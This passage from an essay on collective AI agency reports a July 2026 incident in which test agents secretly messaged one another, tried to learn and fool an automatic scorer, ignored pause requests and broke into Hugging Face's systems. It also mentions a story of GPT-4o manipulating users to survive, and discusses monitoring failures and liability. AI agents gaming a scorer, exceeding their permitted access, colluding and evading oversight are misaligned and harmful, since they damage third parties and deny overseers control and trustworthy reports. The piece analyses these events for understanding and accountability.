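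Riedl measured how well three agents together predicted the group's later error. The result was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third, where the agents also differed most consistently from one another. But a third agent added almost no predictive information beyond the best pair. The agents seem to have coordinated simply by responding to the same feedback.

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better, which fits a game that requires agents to share an aim and respond differently. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this sort of test because developers often claim that their multi-agent systems are more than the sum of their parts. It also describes the third instruction as steering the agents out of a chaotic regime. That fits the coordination measure,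 but success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

Riedl used only one task and points out that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought. Synergy doesn't imply a group goal either, because every agent had already been instructed to help match the number. To find a goal that might belong to the group alone, we need a case where the agents pursued something nobody had asked them to do.

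### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, and intended each agent to work alone. Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Many of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

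These agents were a small and unusual minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Agents usually looked for a way to cheat because the test's designers had unintentionally given them an impossible task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

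The agents soon had a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they spent days trying to learn how it worked and how to fool it. METR thinks the attack was mainly a search for clues about the scorer, not an attempt to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn about the scorer, though some wrote about finding solutions or gaining access that others could use. This reasoning may not reveal what caused their behaviour. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

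#### Whose goal it was

Each agent's own task explains much of the cooperation. Hundreds of agents faced the same obstacle, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, so each had a reason to cooperate even if it cared only about its own result.

It is harder to explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make their own runs fail but would give the others useful information. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) discusses an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then went ahead when another agent reminded it of its promise. Recruiters for these experiments often looked for agents with little computing budget left, and told one that it had no score to lose, so such volunteers gave up very little. Their willingness to help at all looks like loyalty to a group, but it could also come from a separate inclination in each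 agent, since METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

The best evidence for a group goal is that the work outlasted individual agents. The agent that set up the board passed its notes to another, which sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of thirty agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this second agent. Newcomers also took up projects that others had begun. For the brothers' firm, changing the members while keeping the records was a way to find out where a goal came from. That test is much weaker here because most of the newcomers were instances of the same model with the same kind of task, so they might have pursued the same goal even without the records. Greenblatt estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

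The group was also divided. Agents got in the way of one another's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI reports that some called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Another stopped because it had doubts, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. If we modelled the group as a single decision-maker, we might correctly predict that it would keep searching for information about the scorer, but we wouldn't predict the conflicts and refusals.

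On this evidence, each agent probably had its own goal of passing the test, and only the plan belonged to the group, since no single agent carried out all of it. They all seem to have treated the attack as a means to an end. An experiment could check this by telling the agents that the scorer looked only at the answer, which was true. If they submitted their answers and stopped, their separate goals would be enough to explain what happened. If they found new reasons to continue the board's projects, that would suggest the group itself sustained a goal.

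The group's influence doesn't depend on how this turns out. METR thinks the agents together reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

### Ideas with human and AI hosts

Groups can also form around ideas that people and AI systems pass to each other. A *meme* is an idea, phrase or habit that spreads by copying, and a *memeplex* is a set of memes that help one another spread. Some memeplexes coordinate their carriers so well that it becomes useful to predict the whole as if it had beliefs and goals. Kulveit calls this larger agent an *egregore* and says it relates to the memeplex as an animal does to its genome. An ideology that seems to act through its followers is an example.

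Until recently, only people could host such a system. Now some of the copying and thinking can happen in language models, through prompts, conversation styles and personas that users share. Kulveit calls the result a cyborg or cyber egregore. It may benefit its hosts, harm them, or do both, and he thinks it is unusual because it can help one kind of host while harming the other. A reader doubted that this was new, since a religion could exhaust its believers while increasing the number of churches.

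Kulveit also cautions that the underlying model isn't, in his view, strategically promoting the personas that appear in its conversations. According to one story, OpenAI's GPT-4o wanted to survive and manipulated its users into fighting for it. He thinks something like that could happen, but that it mostly isn't what we see now.

Selection can produce much the same appearance. Suppose a model produces two personas by accident, each with 100 users who share its prompt. Users of the first recruit 0.5 new users each, on average, and users of the second recruit 1.2. After ten rounds of sharing, the first has no users left, and users of the second are recruiting about 620 people a round. Anyone who studies only the second will find a persona that is very good at getting people to spread it, even though nobody designed it to be.

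To tell the difference, we could close the forum where users share the prompt. If the users find another forum on their own, the people are the ones keeping the prompt in circulation. If the model begins to recommend other forums in unrelated conversations, it becomes much more reasonable to suspect a strategy. The same caution applies to the message board. Agents there often referred to a "swarm" or "collective", and OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents as one of the causes of the incident. So an agent that wrote about the collective may simply have picked up the word from messages it had read.

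### Who should answer for the result

The first argument for holding the group answerable is that people have limited control over AI agents. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Punishing only the company would be absurd, since it may have had no way to foresee or prevent the crime, while the employee could have refrained. Developers and users can likewise take reasonable care and still fail to predict what their agents will do. Punishing one instance in a swarm is also futile if another can take its place.

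Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued, and a secure digital certificate would show which actions were its own. The AI systems in charge would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and close. Over time, the survivors should each come to behave like a single agent. The proposal addresses the problem of counting agents by creating a legal boundary around each one, so that there is no need to find an existing boundary.

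The incentive works only on systems whose choices depend on what the A-corp can do later. In July, recruiters found volunteers among agents whose runs were nearly over, and a fine due the next year would have had little effect on them. A manager that expects to last longer could keep such agents away from the certificate, so the proposal might suit groups with stable management. The message board had no stable management. Grinbaum argues that it exercised real authority over the agents but had a shifting membership, no single decision procedure and no institution through which anyone could hold it responsible. He places it between a mere aggregate and a corporate agent. Blaming a leader wouldn't have worked either, because the agent best known for handing out assignments wasn't the main coordinator of the attack.

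OpenAI's influence on the outcome is clearer. In late May, an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand the significance of either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI had also run the tests without safeguards that it gives its customers. In later trials, the customer version of the system reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own figures, and it improved its monitoring with hindsight, so they may be too favourable. Even so, a much smaller effect would far exceed that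 of removing one of the 700 agents.

The incident was an easy case in one respect, because a single company ran all the agents. In the story of the householder, several developers supplied the models, one of the models was open-source, and the user only tapped "Yes". It would be a poor excuse for any of them to argue that the same damage would have happened without them, because that argument would excuse them all. It seems fairer to ask what each could reasonably have known and changed.

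The same question applies to the hotel's breakfast room. Suppose a table collapses on a guest because the model specified legs that were too thin. The owner had asked only for seating and had no reason to check the dimensions. The brothers are carpenters and could have leaned on the table before delivering it, and the developer could have tested whether its model gives safe measurements. The guest could try to blame the owner, the model and the firm as a group, but that group has no money to compensate him.
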